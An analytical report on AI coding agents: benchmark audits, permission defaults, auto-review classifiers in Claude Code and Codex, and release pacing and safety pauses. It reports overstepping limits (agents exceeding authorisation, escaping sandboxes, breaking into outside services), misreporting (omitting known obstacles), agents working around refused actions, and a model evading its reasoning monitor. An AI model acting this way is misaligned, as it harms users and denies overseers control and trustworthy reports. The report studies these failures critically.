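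Training can also produce unwanted habits, which developers can correct only if they notice them. While training Composer 2, Cursor saw the model start to leave long passages of reasoning in code comments and sometimes use only the command line instead of its other tools. Cursor added rewards and penalties to correct such behaviour, including a penalty for leaving items unfinished on a to-do list the model had started.

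A model may also do more than the user asked. A grader that examines only the final result does not penalise the model for deleting an extra file or opening an extra account along the way, so only other parts of its training can discourage such actions. Good measurements of this effect are scarce. Chen and colleagues cite a study in which reinforcement learning for web search made a model worse at following instructions, but caution that the result depends heavily on the reward and environment. OpenAI held back GPT-6.1 Astra because it did not reliably keep to what users had authorised, though this does not show that reinforcement learning caused the problem. Developers use classifiers to block some of these actions in the finished product.

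Faulty tests can directly reward models for doing more than they were asked. One SWE-bench Verified task came from a code change that fixed three faults in a mathematical function, but the description given to the model mentioned only one. Models often fixed that fault and still failed, because the hidden tests also required the two unrequested fixes.

### What OpenAI found in the SWE-bench tests

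The fault in that task was one of many that OpenAI found when it audited the two coding benchmarks. In February 2026, OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* advised developers to use SWE-bench Pro instead. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* withdrew that advice within months.

| | SWE-bench Verified | SWE-bench Pro |
|---|---|---|
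| Tasks | 500 | 731 in the public set |
| What OpenAI examined | 138 tasks that its o3 model did not solve consistently in 64 runs | The whole public set by software, then 286 suspect tasks more closely |
| Faulty tasks | 59.4% of the 138 | 27.4% of the set according to agents and a researcher, 34.1% according to engineers |
| Rise in the best score before the audit | 74.9% to 80.9% in six months | 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months |

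The 59.4% figure for Verified applies only to tasks that o3 had trouble with, not to the whole benchmark. It amounts to about 82 tasks, or 16% of the full set. Many had tests that rejected correct answers, for example by requiring a function name that the description never mentioned. The best models already scored 80.9%, which left little room for real improvement to show.

OpenAI also found signs that models had seen the answers. It had GPT-5 question three models, one each from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, for up to 15 turns about each task. All three could reproduce original fixes or exact details of the problem descriptions for some tasks. The code comes from public projects that many developers use as training data, so any training on the benchmark may have been accidental. But a model that has memorized the required function name can pass a test that an equally skilled model without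 that knowledge would fail.

The faults in SWE-bench Pro distort scores in both directions. Some tests reject correct work, while others check so little that an incomplete fix passes. Engineers named weak tests as the main fault in 9.4% of all tasks, more than any other fault. A model could therefore honestly score above 70% even if about 30% of tasks are broken. But the faults make small differences in score hard to interpret. For instance, Claude Opus 4.8 leads the open model GLM-5.2 by seven points on this benchmark, half the drop that Cursor produced by removing access to existing fixes.

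OpenAI has a stake in which benchmarks the industry uses, but others also found problems with SWE-Bench Pro. *SWE-Bench Pro is even worse*, an independent audit of the whole set, judged 15% to 24% of the tasks unsolvable. Artificial Analysis, a company that ranks AI models, had already dropped the benchmark because some models copied solutions, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken*.

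Private tests avoid some of these problems. Cursor built CursorBench from its own engineers' work with agents, and the median task requires changes to 181 lines of code, compared with 7 to 10 on the public benchmarks it examined. The instructions are also shorter and vaguer, as real requests tend to be. Models are less likely to have seen the answers, but outsiders cannot inspect the tasks. Cursor reports that Composer 2 scored 61.3% on CursorBench, but it sells the model and also chose the tasks and graded the results.

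## Default permission settings

Training can leave a model inclined to do more than its user asked, so the permission mode matters because it determines which actions an agent may take before anyone checks them. Claude Code and Codex both have some modes that require approval for nearly every action and others that require it for almost none, and users who don't choose a mode get the default.

### Why the default matters

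In an example with invented numbers, a million people use an agent and 70% of them never open its settings. If the developer adds a new mode as an option and a tenth of the other users turn it on, the mode reaches 30,000 people. Making it the default would reach at least 700,000, many of whom would not notice the change.

According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), 62% of Claude Code's users had bypassed its permission checks or clicked "don't ask again" on a shell command (an instruction typed to the operating system). The default therefore probably matters most to newcomers, who approve more of Claude Code's actions by hand than experienced users do.

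The menus around a default also influence what people choose. According to OpenAI's *权限* ("Permissions"), the ChatGPT desktop app always lists the mode that asks the user, but lists automatic review and full access only after the user enables them in the settings. Claude Code makes it easier to loosen control. According to Anthropic's documentation, when it asks about a shell command, one possible answer is "Yes, and switch to auto mode", which lets the user allow that command and hand over most later decisions with a single keystroke.

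### From approving every action to a second model

Until August 2026, Claude Code normally started in a mode that asked users to approve its actions. Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code* describes a default requiring approval for every file write and shell command, and *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (2026) adds that reading outside the starting folder required approval. The invoice repair described earlier would have stopped about eight times in twenty minutes for approval of edits and repeated test runs. Frequent stops cause approval fatigue, in which people accept requests without reading them.

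An allow-list cuts the number of requests by letting the user approve a type of command once. A narrow rule, such as permission to run the code formatter, removes a harmless prompt, but a rule that allows any Python program lets the agent do nearly anything, because such a program can delete files, send data over the internet or start other programs. In June 2026, 49.5% of active users of Claude Code's terminal version had written a rule for shell commands, and Anthropic found that rules this broad were common.

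*Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) reports that a "sizable minority" of Codex users at OpenAI allowed every command beginning with "python". One settings file let Codex start another copy of itself with the safeguards off.

A sandbox removes permission prompts by limiting what a command can reach. Codex's standard mode, described in OpenAI's *Sandbox*, lets the agent edit files in the project folder and run routine commands there. The operating system enforces the boundary, including on any program the agent starts, and Codex asks before crossing it. Claude Code also has a sandbox, but users have to switch it on. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* calls sandboxing safe but high-maintenance, because each new ability needs configuring.

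A full bypass removes nearly all prompts without adding another check. In Claude Code it is called --dangerously-skip-permissions, and Anthropic recommends it only on isolated machines. Codex's Full Access mode removes the sandbox along with the prompts. In its August announcement, Anthropic said that 25% of interactive Claude Code sessions started with the checks bypassed, so many people who were tired of the default had switched to the least cautious option.

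Both companies responded in the spring of 2026 by assigning approvals to a second model. The table compares the defaults of four products on the dates shown.

| Product | Date | What the agent may do alone | Who decides on the rest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | March 2026 | Read project files | The user |
| Claude Code | November 2026 | Read files and edit those in the project | A classifier |
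| Codex | September 2026 | Edit project files and run routine commands in a sandbox | The user |
| Cursor | October 2025 | Run commands in a sandbox without internet access (on a Mac) | The user |
| ChatGPT agent mode | June 2026 | Browse and act on websites | The model |

The entry for Cursor follows common accounts of its October 2025 version. It has not been checked against the company's documentation, and the default may have changed before the product became Grok Build. The entry for ChatGPT agent mode, which controls a remote browser, comes from *How Agents Ask for Permission* (Michael and Roesner, 2026). Michael and Roesner found no way to approve or deny the agent's actions in that browser. The agent opened Gmail without asking, although ChatGPT's ordinary chat mode asked first. OpenAI promises that the agent will ask for confirmation before high-impact actions. This is compatible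 with the finding if the model decides which actions are high-impact, but then the user cannot adjust the standard.

### OpenAI's Auto-review

OpenAI released Auto-review in April 2026. When Codex requests something outside its sandbox, a separate agent assesses the request based on the user's instructions, the security policy and the damage it could do. OpenAI separates the two agents because the one doing the job is under pressure to treat a permission check as another obstacle. If the reviewer refuses, it returns a reason, and in more than half of those cases Codex then finds an acceptable way to continue.

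Trębacz and colleagues illustrate the effect with 10,000 actions from OpenAI's own use. Of these, 9,280 stayed inside the sandbox. The reviewer approved 713 of the other 720 and rejected seven. Codex found another way in four of the rejected cases and stopped to ask the user in three. Manual approval would have required 720 stops, 240 times as many, which is close to the company's overall estimate of about 200 times. If each stop left the agent idle for two minutes, manual approval would add 24 hours of waiting and Auto-review would add six minutes.

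An approval rate of about 99% shows only that the reviewer is convenient, since a reviewer that approved everything would score 100%. OpenAI's more exact figure, 99.1%, comes from requests that its staff had already approved, and some staff may have approved requests without reading them.

To test the reviewer's safety, OpenAI used cases it had partly or wholly made up. The reviewer rejected 90.3% of actions that went beyond the user's request. It also rejected 99.3% of prompt injections in the three categories OpenAI counted, or 90.2% across all categories. OpenAI says most of the extra misses were not serious. It also warns that testers were able to mislead the reviewer, and that the reviewer never checks what Codex does inside the sandbox.

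Auto-review was still optional in the latest documentation found. OpenAI named the user as the default reviewer in May, and in early September its instructions still recommended starting with the mode that asks the user. *Codex CLI v0.147.0* (Vaughan, 2026) reports that an August release added a command-line option to hand approvals to the reviewer, which suggests that users still had to choose it. The default may differ for models with strong cybersecurity abilities, because *Codex CLI's Cyber-Safety Model* (Vaughan, 2026) describes a separate change to how those models handle approvals.

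Inside the company, OpenAI turns Auto-review on but forbids Full Access and restricts which internet addresses Codex can contact. Staff therefore see fewer prompts, but there are tighter limits on what Codex can do. OpenAI also made some customer settings stricter. According to *Codex CLI Permission Hardening* (Vaughan, 2026), it removed a popular shortcut for automatic runs and changed the Linux and Windows sandbox to block forbidden files in cases where it had previously allowed access.

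### Anthropic's auto mode

Anthropic previewed auto mode in March 2026, about a month before OpenAI released Auto-review. In auto mode, Claude Code can read files and edit those in the project without a check, since version control can undo the edits. Most other actions, including shell commands and web requests, go to a classifier. Its first stage gives a quick yes or no and leans towards blocking. If it flags an action, a slower second stage reasons in writing before deciding.

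The classifier receives the user's messages and the agent's actions, but not the agent's explanations or the pages and files it has read. This prevents the agent from persuading the classifier to approve an action, and keeps hostile text in those pages and files from reaching the classifier. However, the classifier sometimes cannot determine where a detail came from, such as the name of a job the agent is trying to cancel.

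In one of Anthropic's examples, a user asks the agent to "clean up old branches". The agent lists the branches on the shared server and tries to delete a group of them. The classifier should block this because the request was vague, the deletion cannot be undone, and the user may have meant only the branches on their own computer. Claude then looks for another way to proceed. After three blocks in a row, or twenty in a session, Claude Code goes back to asking the user.

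Besides changing permissions, auto mode nudges Claude to keep working without stopping for clarifying questions, according to Anthropic's documentation. Claude Code had been stopping to ask most often on complex tasks, so the new default weakens a second check on work where a misunderstanding is likely.

Auto mode became the default on the Pro, Max and Team plans on 14 August. Anthropic had planned to extend it to large enterprises and API customers within about a month, but *Choose a permission mode* still listed manual approval for them on 23 September. By late November, the documentation listed auto mode as the default for interactive terminal and VS Code sessions on every plan, starting with version 2.1.283. Manual mode is still the default for scripted runs and for sessions in organisations with Anthropic's configuration for HIPAA, the American health-privacy law. Administrators can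 turn auto mode off.

On 22 October Anthropic announced that auto mode would become the default in most Claude apps the following week, again for Pro, Max and Team customers. The change extended the default beyond programmers to people who use Claude for office work and errands. Anthropic said it had used its findings to strengthen auto mode in all its products, but the data it published cover only Claude Code.

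### Testing Anthropic's safety case

In March, Anthropic wrote that auto mode was "arguably a regression" for someone who carefully approves every action. By August, it was asking whether auto mode was at least as safe as an average user clicking through prompts. Auto mode could be safer than the average user and less safe than the careful one, so the two comparisons are compatible, but the August one sets a lower standard.

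Anthropic's first piece of evidence is that users approve 97% of permission prompts, up from the 93% it reported in March. But users who read every prompt carefully would also have a high approval rate if nearly all the requests were harmless. OpenAI's reviewer, which does process every request, approves about 99%. Anthropic adds that users reject 39% of the plans Claude presents, so they can be critical. But people reject plans for many reasons besides danger, such as preferring a different design.

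Users started 25% of sessions with checks bypassed, which shows that manual approval was not working for many people. Auto mode is safer than no checks, but making it the default does little for this group. Claude Code keeps a user's chosen starting mode, though it may ask once whether to switch, and a command-line flag that bypasses the checks overrides the default. The new default automatically moves only people who had been approving actions by hand, and whether it makes them safer depends on how well they were reviewing those actions.

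Anthropic's main evidence on that question is an experiment with 1,053 paid professional testers. They worked on code in an environment built for the study, and partway through each session the software replaced one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command. Nothing dangerous ran if the tester approved it. The testers knew that someone was evaluating them but not what for. Anthropic then gave the same commands to auto mode. Its published totals imply this breakdown:

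| | Tester blocked | Tester approved |
|---|---|---|
| Auto mode blocked | 137 | 800 |
| Auto mode allowed | 6 | 110 |

The testers caught 13.6% of the commands and auto mode caught 89%. Together they would have caught 89.6%, so reviewers this inattentive would add almost nothing to the classifier. The testers' catch rate also fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more prompts.

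The difference is far too large to be chance. It is good evidence that a long series of prompts is a poor safeguard, but weaker evidence about how developers protect their own work. The testers had less reason to read closely because they had no customer records to lose and no colleagues who would have to repair the damage. However, knowing they were being evaluated may have made them read more closely. The commands were also clearly dangerous, which probably helped both sides.

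Real overreach is subtler, and in March Anthropic tested the classifier on 52 actions from real sessions in which Claude had gone beyond what the user authorised. The classifier missed 17% of them, or about nine. With so few cases, the true rate could plausibly be from 9% to 30%. The set includes only actions that an employee refused or that someone flagged afterwards, so it leaves out overreach that nobody noticed. Because people had refused some of these actions, the 17% can't be used to judge whether a careful person would have done better or worse than the classifier.

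In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the classifier recognised the danger but wrongly concluded that the user had consented. A request to "clean up the PR" (pull request), for example, does not authorise the agent to overwrite the project's history. Anthropic tried to fix this by rewriting the classifier's instructions, but every attempt made the classifier worse overall.

A stricter classifier would block more legitimate work. In March the full system blocked 0.4% of harmless actions. If ten of every 10,000 actions were overreaching, it would block about eight of those and about 40 harmless ones, so five in six blocks would be false alarms. If every block ended the session, users would soon return to bypassing the checks. Most false alarms cause little disruption when the system blocks only the action and lets Claude try something else. Anthropic has since changed the classifier's model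 and given it more information, so the March figures may no longer hold.

Anthropic also examined real sessions from May and June that its safety systems had flagged. A model judged that 6.3% of the manually approved sessions contained serious harm that the user had not explicitly asked for, compared with 2.4% of those in auto mode. These are shares of flagged sessions, so they do not measure the risk in an ordinary session. If the systems flagged 10 in every 1,000 manual sessions and 30 in every 1,000 auto sessions, auto mode would have the higher rate of serious harm, at 0.72 per 1,000 sessions compared with 0.63 for manual approval. Anthropic did not publish the flagging rates. Users also chose their own modes and may have kept manual approval for riskier work.

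Anthropic ran or paid for all of these tests, which compare auto mode with manual approval or with no checks. None compares it with a sandbox where the agent can do routine work freely and needs approval only to act outside it, which is roughly Codex's default. So even if Anthropic is right about manual approval, the tests don't show that auto mode is the best replacement.

### Independent studies

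How well people review an agent's actions seems to depend heavily on what they see. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, Yan (2026) had 113 people outside the software industry supervise an agent through a simulated day of email, travel and shopping. Seven of the agent's 18 actions went beyond the assigned task, such as adding travel insurance for $12 or reading private messages. Every description was in plain language.

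| Permission system | Overreach blocked | Prompts per person | Time spent |
|---|---|---|---|
| The user approves every action | 59.6% | 18.0 | 142 seconds |
| A model approves some and the user decides the rest | 53.9% | 10.0 | 120 seconds |
| The user sets rules in advance | 39.6% | 10.9 | 129 seconds |

Participants in Yan's study who were asked to approve every action blocked at more than four times the rate of Anthropic's testers, but the two studies measured very different things. Yan's participants saw short descriptions of 18 actions in a few minutes, and more than a third of those actions were overreach. Anthropic's testers faced one dangerous command among a series of technical prompts. The results suggest that people review better when prompts are few and easy to understand, though neither study tested this directly.

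The model in the second system referred all seven overreaching actions to the user, and users approved 46% of them. Claude Code's classifier blocks an action first and usually lets Claude try another way, so an inattentive user has fewer chances to approve something harmful. Not every approval in Yan's study was a mistake. Most participants allowed the agent to call the airport and confirm a flight, which many people would welcome.

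The poor result for advance rules is more surprising. Participants could choose "allow", "ask" or "never" for four types of action, and they chose "ask" for 81% of their rules. Most decisions therefore came back to them, and they approved more overreach than the other groups. Yan's groups had only 34 to 44 people each, and recruitment for the group that set rules continued after random assignment had ended. The gap between the first two systems is small enough to be due to chance.

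A setting may also do something different from what its name suggests. Michael and Roesner tried five commercial agents from Anthropic and OpenAI in May and June 2026, in work partly funded by gifts from Microsoft. They chose "Needs approval" for an email tool in the ordinary Claude chatbot, but Claude created a draft without asking. The browser's technical log marked the action as needing no approval. They could prevent this only by blocking the tool. Codex, by contrast, had a visible switch for automatic review, which was off by default, but the switch applied to every tool at once.

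Michael and Roesner conclude that companies tend to offer either constant prompts or an automatic reviewer that users can barely inspect or control. They also reviewed 21 other designs, mostly from academic researchers, and found none that combined low user effort, precise rules and consistent enforcement. The research therefore contains promising parts, but no finished system that companies could have adopted.

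Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Let the Agent Do It?*, asked software practitioners how they make these decisions. They interviewed 18 people and then surveyed 115, of whom 107 answered the questions on permissions.

| Reported habit or limit | Share |
|---|---|
| Reads permission requests carefully | 47.7% |
| Skims them | 33.6% |
| Approves by default | 20.6% |
| Has become less careful over time | 33.6% |
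| Checks requests to write, delete or gain more privileges more closely | 76.6% |
| Would never grant access to sensitive data | 61.7% |

The answers are self-reported, so the volunteers may exaggerate how carefully they read requests, and they may care more about permissions than most users do. Even so, if people click quickly through harmless requests and slow down for deletions, an average approval rate will make them look more careless than they are. Salerno and colleagues also warn that repeated approval can reflect tiredness or a deadline. Software that learns a user's preferences from past clicks could turn those lapses into permanent permission.

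One interviewee refused several of Codex's requests and found that it continued by another method. He could not tell whether the new method respected the limit he had set. Auto mode and Auto-review both encourage an agent to look for an alternative after a block, and OpenAI counts this as recovery. Looking for an alternative is useful if the agent finds a safer method, but the user may have wanted to forbid the result as well as the method. Salerno and colleagues recommend that permission systems let users specify whether they are refusing one action or ruling out a whole approach.

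### Rivalry, user demand and safety evidence

Fewer interruptions make an agent easier to sell. Anthropic advertises that Team and Enterprise customers who adopted auto mode complete about 25% more pull requests, though enthusiastic users may have adopted it first. It also says auto mode makes Claude Opus 5 more practical to leave running for hours. It stopped charging subscribers for the classifier's tokens to remove one objection.

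Companies can compete on safety too. An evaluation that Anthropic commissioned from Trajectory Labs found that none of 720 prompt-injection attempts succeeded against Claude models in auto mode, while 5.83% succeeded against GPT-5.6 Sol in Codex with Auto-review. The test used July versions of both products with the same outside browser tool, and OpenAI updated Auto-review before Anthropic published the result. Claude resisted almost as well with no permission checks, so the result reflects the models more than the modes. Still, Anthropic expected customers to care about the comparison, which gives OpenAI a commercial reason to improve its score.

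User demand best explains why both companies built an automatic reviewer. They released the two within about a month of each other, and both said they did so because people tired of prompts were writing reckless rules or turning off the checks. Each company could see this in its own usage records, regardless of what its rival did. The companies chose which records to publish, but Salerno and colleagues heard similar complaints from practitioners.

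Rivalry may explain why Anthropic went further and changed the default. Codex could already edit project files and run routine commands without asking, while Claude Code's manual mode stopped for each edit, so Anthropic had more interruptions to remove. OpenAI could let users decide on the few requests that crossed the sandbox boundary. This explanation fits the defaults the two companies chose, but neither has published the internal discussions that would confirm it. A company with no competitors would also have wanted its customers to run longer jobs.

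Safety evidence seems to have affected the timing. Anthropic spent nearly five months on testing and improvement between the preview and the first default change, and it kept manual approval for its largest customers for longer. But the evidence mainly showed that approval works badly when people don't pay attention. Anthropic could have responded by turning on its sandbox by default and asking fewer, clearer questions, which Yan's results suggest might help. Instead, it chose the option that lets agents run longest without a person, which also suited its business best.

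## Launch dates, testing time and pauses

Rivalry may affect when AI companies release new models as well as which default permissions they choose. Amar Ujala, an Indian newspaper, counted 44 models that Google, OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta released between the start of 2026 and 18 November, or about one a week. A company that rushes a release to answer a rival's launch has to shorten some of its work, and that may include safety testing, which is one of the last steps before a release.

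### Launches close together

OpenAI released 14 of those models, Anthropic 12, Google 11 and Meta 7. Twelve of the 44 appeared in the six weeks from 7 October, or one every three or four days, compared with one every nine days earlier in the year. The newspaper counted each size of model separately, which makes the pace look faster than it was. Google's four releases that autumn, for example, were all versions of Gemini 4.

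On 5 February 2026 Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.6 and OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex within minutes of each other. The shared date could be a coincidence, although it looks like a reaction. If each company independently picked ten launch days at random from the 230 weekdays between 1 January and 18 November, the chance of at least one shared day would be 36%. If both launched only on Tuesdays, Wednesdays and Thursdays, it would be 54%.

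The shared hour is less likely to be a coincidence. TechCrunch reported that both companies had planned to launch at 10 a.m. California time and that Anthropic then moved its launch 15 minutes earlier. If Anthropic did this to launch first, it was reacting to a rival, but it lost at most 15 minutes of testing.

Launches also bunch together when something outside the companies sets the dates. The programming blogger codingwithroby (2026) listed five leading models released or restored between 1 and 16 July 2026. Two of those dates are weak evidence of rivalry because they followed government action. Claude Fable 5 returned on 1 July after a 19-day government suspension, and OpenAI made GPT-5.6 Sol generally available on 9 July after a government review.

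Better tools could explain a faster pace overall. Ethan Mollick, a professor who writes about AI at work, argued in June 2026 that launches were speeding up only at Anthropic and OpenAI, as expected if their own agents were helping to build the next products. *Plotting AI model release cadence* (2026) checked this against a count of major releases since early 2023 and found the pace rising at two of five laboratories, though the counts are small (13 releases for Anthropic and 11 for OpenAI). Rivalry alone does not explain why only two sped up, since all five compete with one another.

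### Signs that a rival moved a date

Better evidence would be an internal message that ties a launch to a rival's, or a planned date that moved after the rival's launch. A researcher could also test the timing statistically by measuring the average wait between each Google launch and OpenAI's next one, then shuffling OpenAI's dates thousands of times while keeping its usual weekdays and overall pace. If the real waits were shorter than nearly all the shuffled ones, chance would be a poor explanation. The researcher would still have to allow for conferences and government reviews.

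The closest thing to such evidence is a run of releases in late 2025. Google released Gemini 3 on 18 November, Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.5 six days later, and OpenAI released GPT-5.2 on 11 December. S&P Global (2026) wrote that Gemini 3 "kicked off a flurry" of announcements, and Willison judged, mostly by feel, that a new model became the best five times that November. But a model can't be built in six days, so Google's launch could have affected only the last steps of Anthropic's.

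OpenAI's case is more revealing because some of its internal messages leaked. Banker's *Успехът на Google на пазара на AI забавя плановете на OpenAI* (2025), citing The Information, reports that after Gemini 3, Altman warned staff in a memo that revenue growth could slow to between 5% and 10% by 2026. The memo was about strategy and set no launch date. In early December, Altman declared a "code red" to improve ChatGPT. The Verge then reported, citing unnamed sources, that OpenAI had moved up the release of GPT-5.2 from later in the month. Fidji Simo, who ran OpenAI's products, said the model had been in development for months and that the code red was not the reason for releasing it that week.

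If The Verge was right, OpenAI gave up perhaps two weeks that it might have spent on safety tests, improving the model or preparing the announcement. Even proof that a company changed a launch date would not show that it tested less, because it could have been holding a finished and fully tested model until a rival moved.

### How long the tests take

The most direct evidence on testing time comes from the Financial Times, which reported in April 2025 that OpenAI's staff and outside testers were getting days for evaluations that had once taken months. Its sources were eight people familiar with the testing, and they blamed competition. Some testers had less than a week for o3, a reasoning model, whereas OpenAI had spent six months testing GPT-4 before its release in 2023. One person who had tested GPT-4 said that some dangerous abilities were found only after two months.

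OpenAI replied that automated tests had made its evaluations more efficient and that it balanced speed and thoroughness well. *OpenAI says it may adjust its safety requirements* (2025) reported days later that the company was relying more on automated evaluations to speed up product development, though it had not abandoned human-led testing.

The newspaper's account and the company's reply can both be true. Suppose testers have a 50% chance of finding a certain danger within 60 days, with the same chance each day. In one week, they would have about an 8% chance of finding it. If automation let them do ten times as much testing per day, that would rise to 55%. But automation helps only if the tests check for the right danger, and the dangers that took two months to find in GPT-4 were presumably ones nobody had thought to write a test for. METR wrote that it had evaluated o3 before its release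 in a relatively short time and only with simple harnesses.

By November 2026 OpenAI required a safety review before employees could use a new model for practical work, and another before the public could. OpenAI said in *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) that its new requirements "slow the pace of model releases". This suggests that the trend of 2025 had reversed, at least for the most capable models, although the claim is OpenAI's account of its own testing.

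### Late system cards

Some developers released products before publishing the results of their safety tests. OpenAI published the system card for deep research on 25 February 2025, 23 days after the agent became available to its first subscribers. Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro that March and published its model card, which serves the same purpose, about three weeks later. OpenAI released GPT-4.1 in April and published no system card, saying that the model was not at the frontier.

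When a card comes out late, outsiders cannot look for gaps in the testing until customers are already relying on the product. The testing itself may not have been late, since a company can finish its tests and be slow to write them up.

OpenAI published the system cards for its leading autumn 2026 models on time. The *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) is dated 3 September, when the rollout began, and the *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) came out on launch day, 17 November. The cards also contained more than earlier ones. In April, thezvi wrote in *GPT 5.5* that that model's card was "stingy" compared with Anthropic's, and doubted that its tests would reveal a new danger. The GPT-6 Astra card has more than 25 pages on how well a monitor can follow the model's reasoning, and it includes alignment tests by Britain's AI Security Institute and Apollo Research, a British testing organisation.

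### A clause about rivals

OpenAI put the influence of rivals in writing. Its Preparedness Framework is the policy that sets which dangerous abilities call for which safeguards. In the version of April 2025, the company reserved the right to adjust its requirements if another leading developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI's *Updating our Preparedness Framework* attaches four conditions. OpenAI would have to:

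- confirm that the risks had really changed;
- acknowledge the adjustment publicly;
- judge that it did not meaningfully raise the overall risk of severe harm;
- keep its safeguards "at a level more protective", presumably than the rival's.

A reasonable argument for this is that once criminals can get dangerous help from a rival's model, OpenAI prevents little extra harm by holding back a similar one, and loses customers to a less careful seller while it waits.

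The problem is that every developer can reason this way. If three companies have such a clause and one drops most of its safeguards, the second may drop to just above that level, and the third may then cite both to justify weakening its own, so that the least careful company sets the level for all three. Each company could also honestly find that its own change added little to the overall risk, even if the changes together added a lot. Fortune (2025) reported criticism of the clause within a day or so of its publication.

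In May 2026, OpenAI called the framework "the foundation" of how it manages the most serious risks (OpenAI, 2026). By August it was rewriting the document, much of which dated from 2023, according to The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI To Rewrite Preparedness Framework, Pauses Frontier RL Training*. OpenAI's announcement that month does not mention the clause about rivals. The company probably had not used the clause for GPT-6 Astra, because it would have to acknowledge doing so publicly and its statements on the model describe tighter safeguards.

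### The pauses of 2026

In July 2026 OpenAI's agents left an isolated test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face and four other services. Fortune (2026) reported that OpenAI did not learn of the Hugging Face break-in for a week. OpenAI then stopped much of the research in which its leading models could run code or reach the internet. It also paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (Forlini, 2026) described this as the first time OpenAI had paused any part of its AI development over safety.

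A second reason for caution appeared on 7 August, when OpenAI said that Astra, an unreleased model, might have reached the "Critical" level for cybersecurity. A model at that level can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without a person guiding each step. The framework required OpenAI to slow Astra's development until it had suitable safeguards. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) suggested that no leading laboratory had slowed one of its own models for this reason before.

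| What OpenAI held back | Reason | How long | What rivals launched meanwhile |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training of its latest models intended for release | The July incident | Two weeks | Uncertain, as the exact dates are not public |
| Its largest planned training run | The July incident and Astra's abilities | Until 28 August | Grok 4.6 |
| Astra's release | Possible Critical cyber ability | 27 days from the warning to the rollout | Grok 4.6, Claude Fable 5.1 |
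| Training and internal use of its leading models | The September incident | 11 days, until 1 October | Claude Opus 5.5, Gemini 4 Argon |
| GPT-6.1 Astra | Exceeding its authority and poor reporting to users | Never released; a successor came 50 days later | Claude Fable 5.2 and more of the Gemini 4 family |

OpenAI had not announced a release date for Astra, so the 27 days do not measure how late it was. 9to5Mac dated the release of Grok 4.6 to 12 August, when OpenAI's largest training run was on hold. Anthropic's Fable 5.1 came out days before Astra, according to Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6 Astra As AI Race Intensifies*. Reuters reported the launch of Opus 5.5 on 22 September, and 9to5Google reported Google's announcement of Gemini 4 Argon on 30 September.

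OpenAI reported "great cost and delays to frontier research" in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), and estimated that its new monitoring used about 20% as much computing as the model work it covered. On-call staff now have 30 minutes to establish that a serious alert is false, and otherwise they are expected to stop the activity, so brief pauses may become routine.

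OpenAI told reporters that its new safeguards were "not a direct reaction to Hugging Face specifically". This is hard to believe fully, because its announcement lists the Hugging Face incident first among the developments that made the work urgent.

Astra reached its first customers on 3 September, with its most advanced cybersecurity functions limited to a small group of testers. Users on the free and cheapest plans were to get no access, according to Gulf News' *OpenAI begins rollout of new powerful AI model GPT-6 Astra*. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) describes a test modelled on the July incident, with very hard tasks and tempting targets outside them. GPT-5.6 Sol went after those targets in 56% of runs and Astra in none. OpenAI designed and ran the test itself, with its usual misuse safeguards switched off.

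On 20 September, less than three weeks after that launch, another of OpenAI's models reached the internet without permission during training. OpenAI stopped training its leading models and using them internally, then resumed both 11 days later, on 1 October, according to a company statement quoted in Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI Resumes Advanced AI Training Following Security Strengthenings*. The public learned of the restart on 23 October. METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, had found further weaknesses in OpenAI's internal systems in an earlier review. OpenAI said it had fixed those that affected its production safeguards, but the reviewers had not verified this, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026).

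Anthropic had its own incidents, disclosing in July that Claude had gained unauthorised access to outside organisations during testing. In *Improving our alignment and security efforts*, published at the end of August, Anthropic said it had halted external cybersecurity evaluations and paused its higher-risk training environments for several weeks. OpenAI gave a more exact length for its pause.

Neither company stopped selling agents. OpenAI kept working on customer products throughout the summer pause, and it launched Dots on 29 September, nine days into the autumn pause. A pause in training does not affect the models already on sale, so customers notice it only if the next model is late, and by then they may not connect the delay to the pause.

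### GPT-6.1 Astra and its replacement

OpenAI announced on 28 September that it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra. Saachi Jain, its head of safety systems, said the model fell short on staying within what users had authorised and on telling them what work it had done, according to CBS News' *OpenAI holds off on releasing new model over safety concerns*. Jain described a trade-off between keeping to those limits and "avoiding laziness" when a task runs into an obstacle, and GPT-6.1 Astra was less lazy than earlier models.

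That trade-off is a problem for companies that sell autonomous agents. Suppose an agent preparing a company's accounts cannot open a colleague's folder. If it stops and asks, the customer may find it lazy. If it finds another way into the folder, it finishes the job but exceeds its authority. Customers can quickly see when an agent gives up but may never notice when it oversteps, so sales alone would reward overstepping.

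OpenAI held back only the largest model of that generation. Amar Ujala's list includes GPT-6.1 Sol in September and GPT-6.1 Terra in the following weeks.

OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra on 17 November, days before Anthropic's stock-market debut (Bloomberg, *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release*, 2026). OpenAI's announcement, *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, opens with claims about quality and price. On Agents' Last Exam, a test of multi-step professional work, OpenAI claimed a lead of 5.5 points over Claude Fable 5.2 at 5% of the cost.

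The system card passages quoted in thezvi's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* are more sober. OpenAI reported that the new models did about as well as GPT-6 Astra on most alignment tests but were more likely to omit known obstacles when reporting their work. It also found that the models had become easier to trick, and then adjusted which high-risk requests they refuse. In some tests, GPT-6.2 Astra was better than its predecessor at evading the software that monitors its reasoning.

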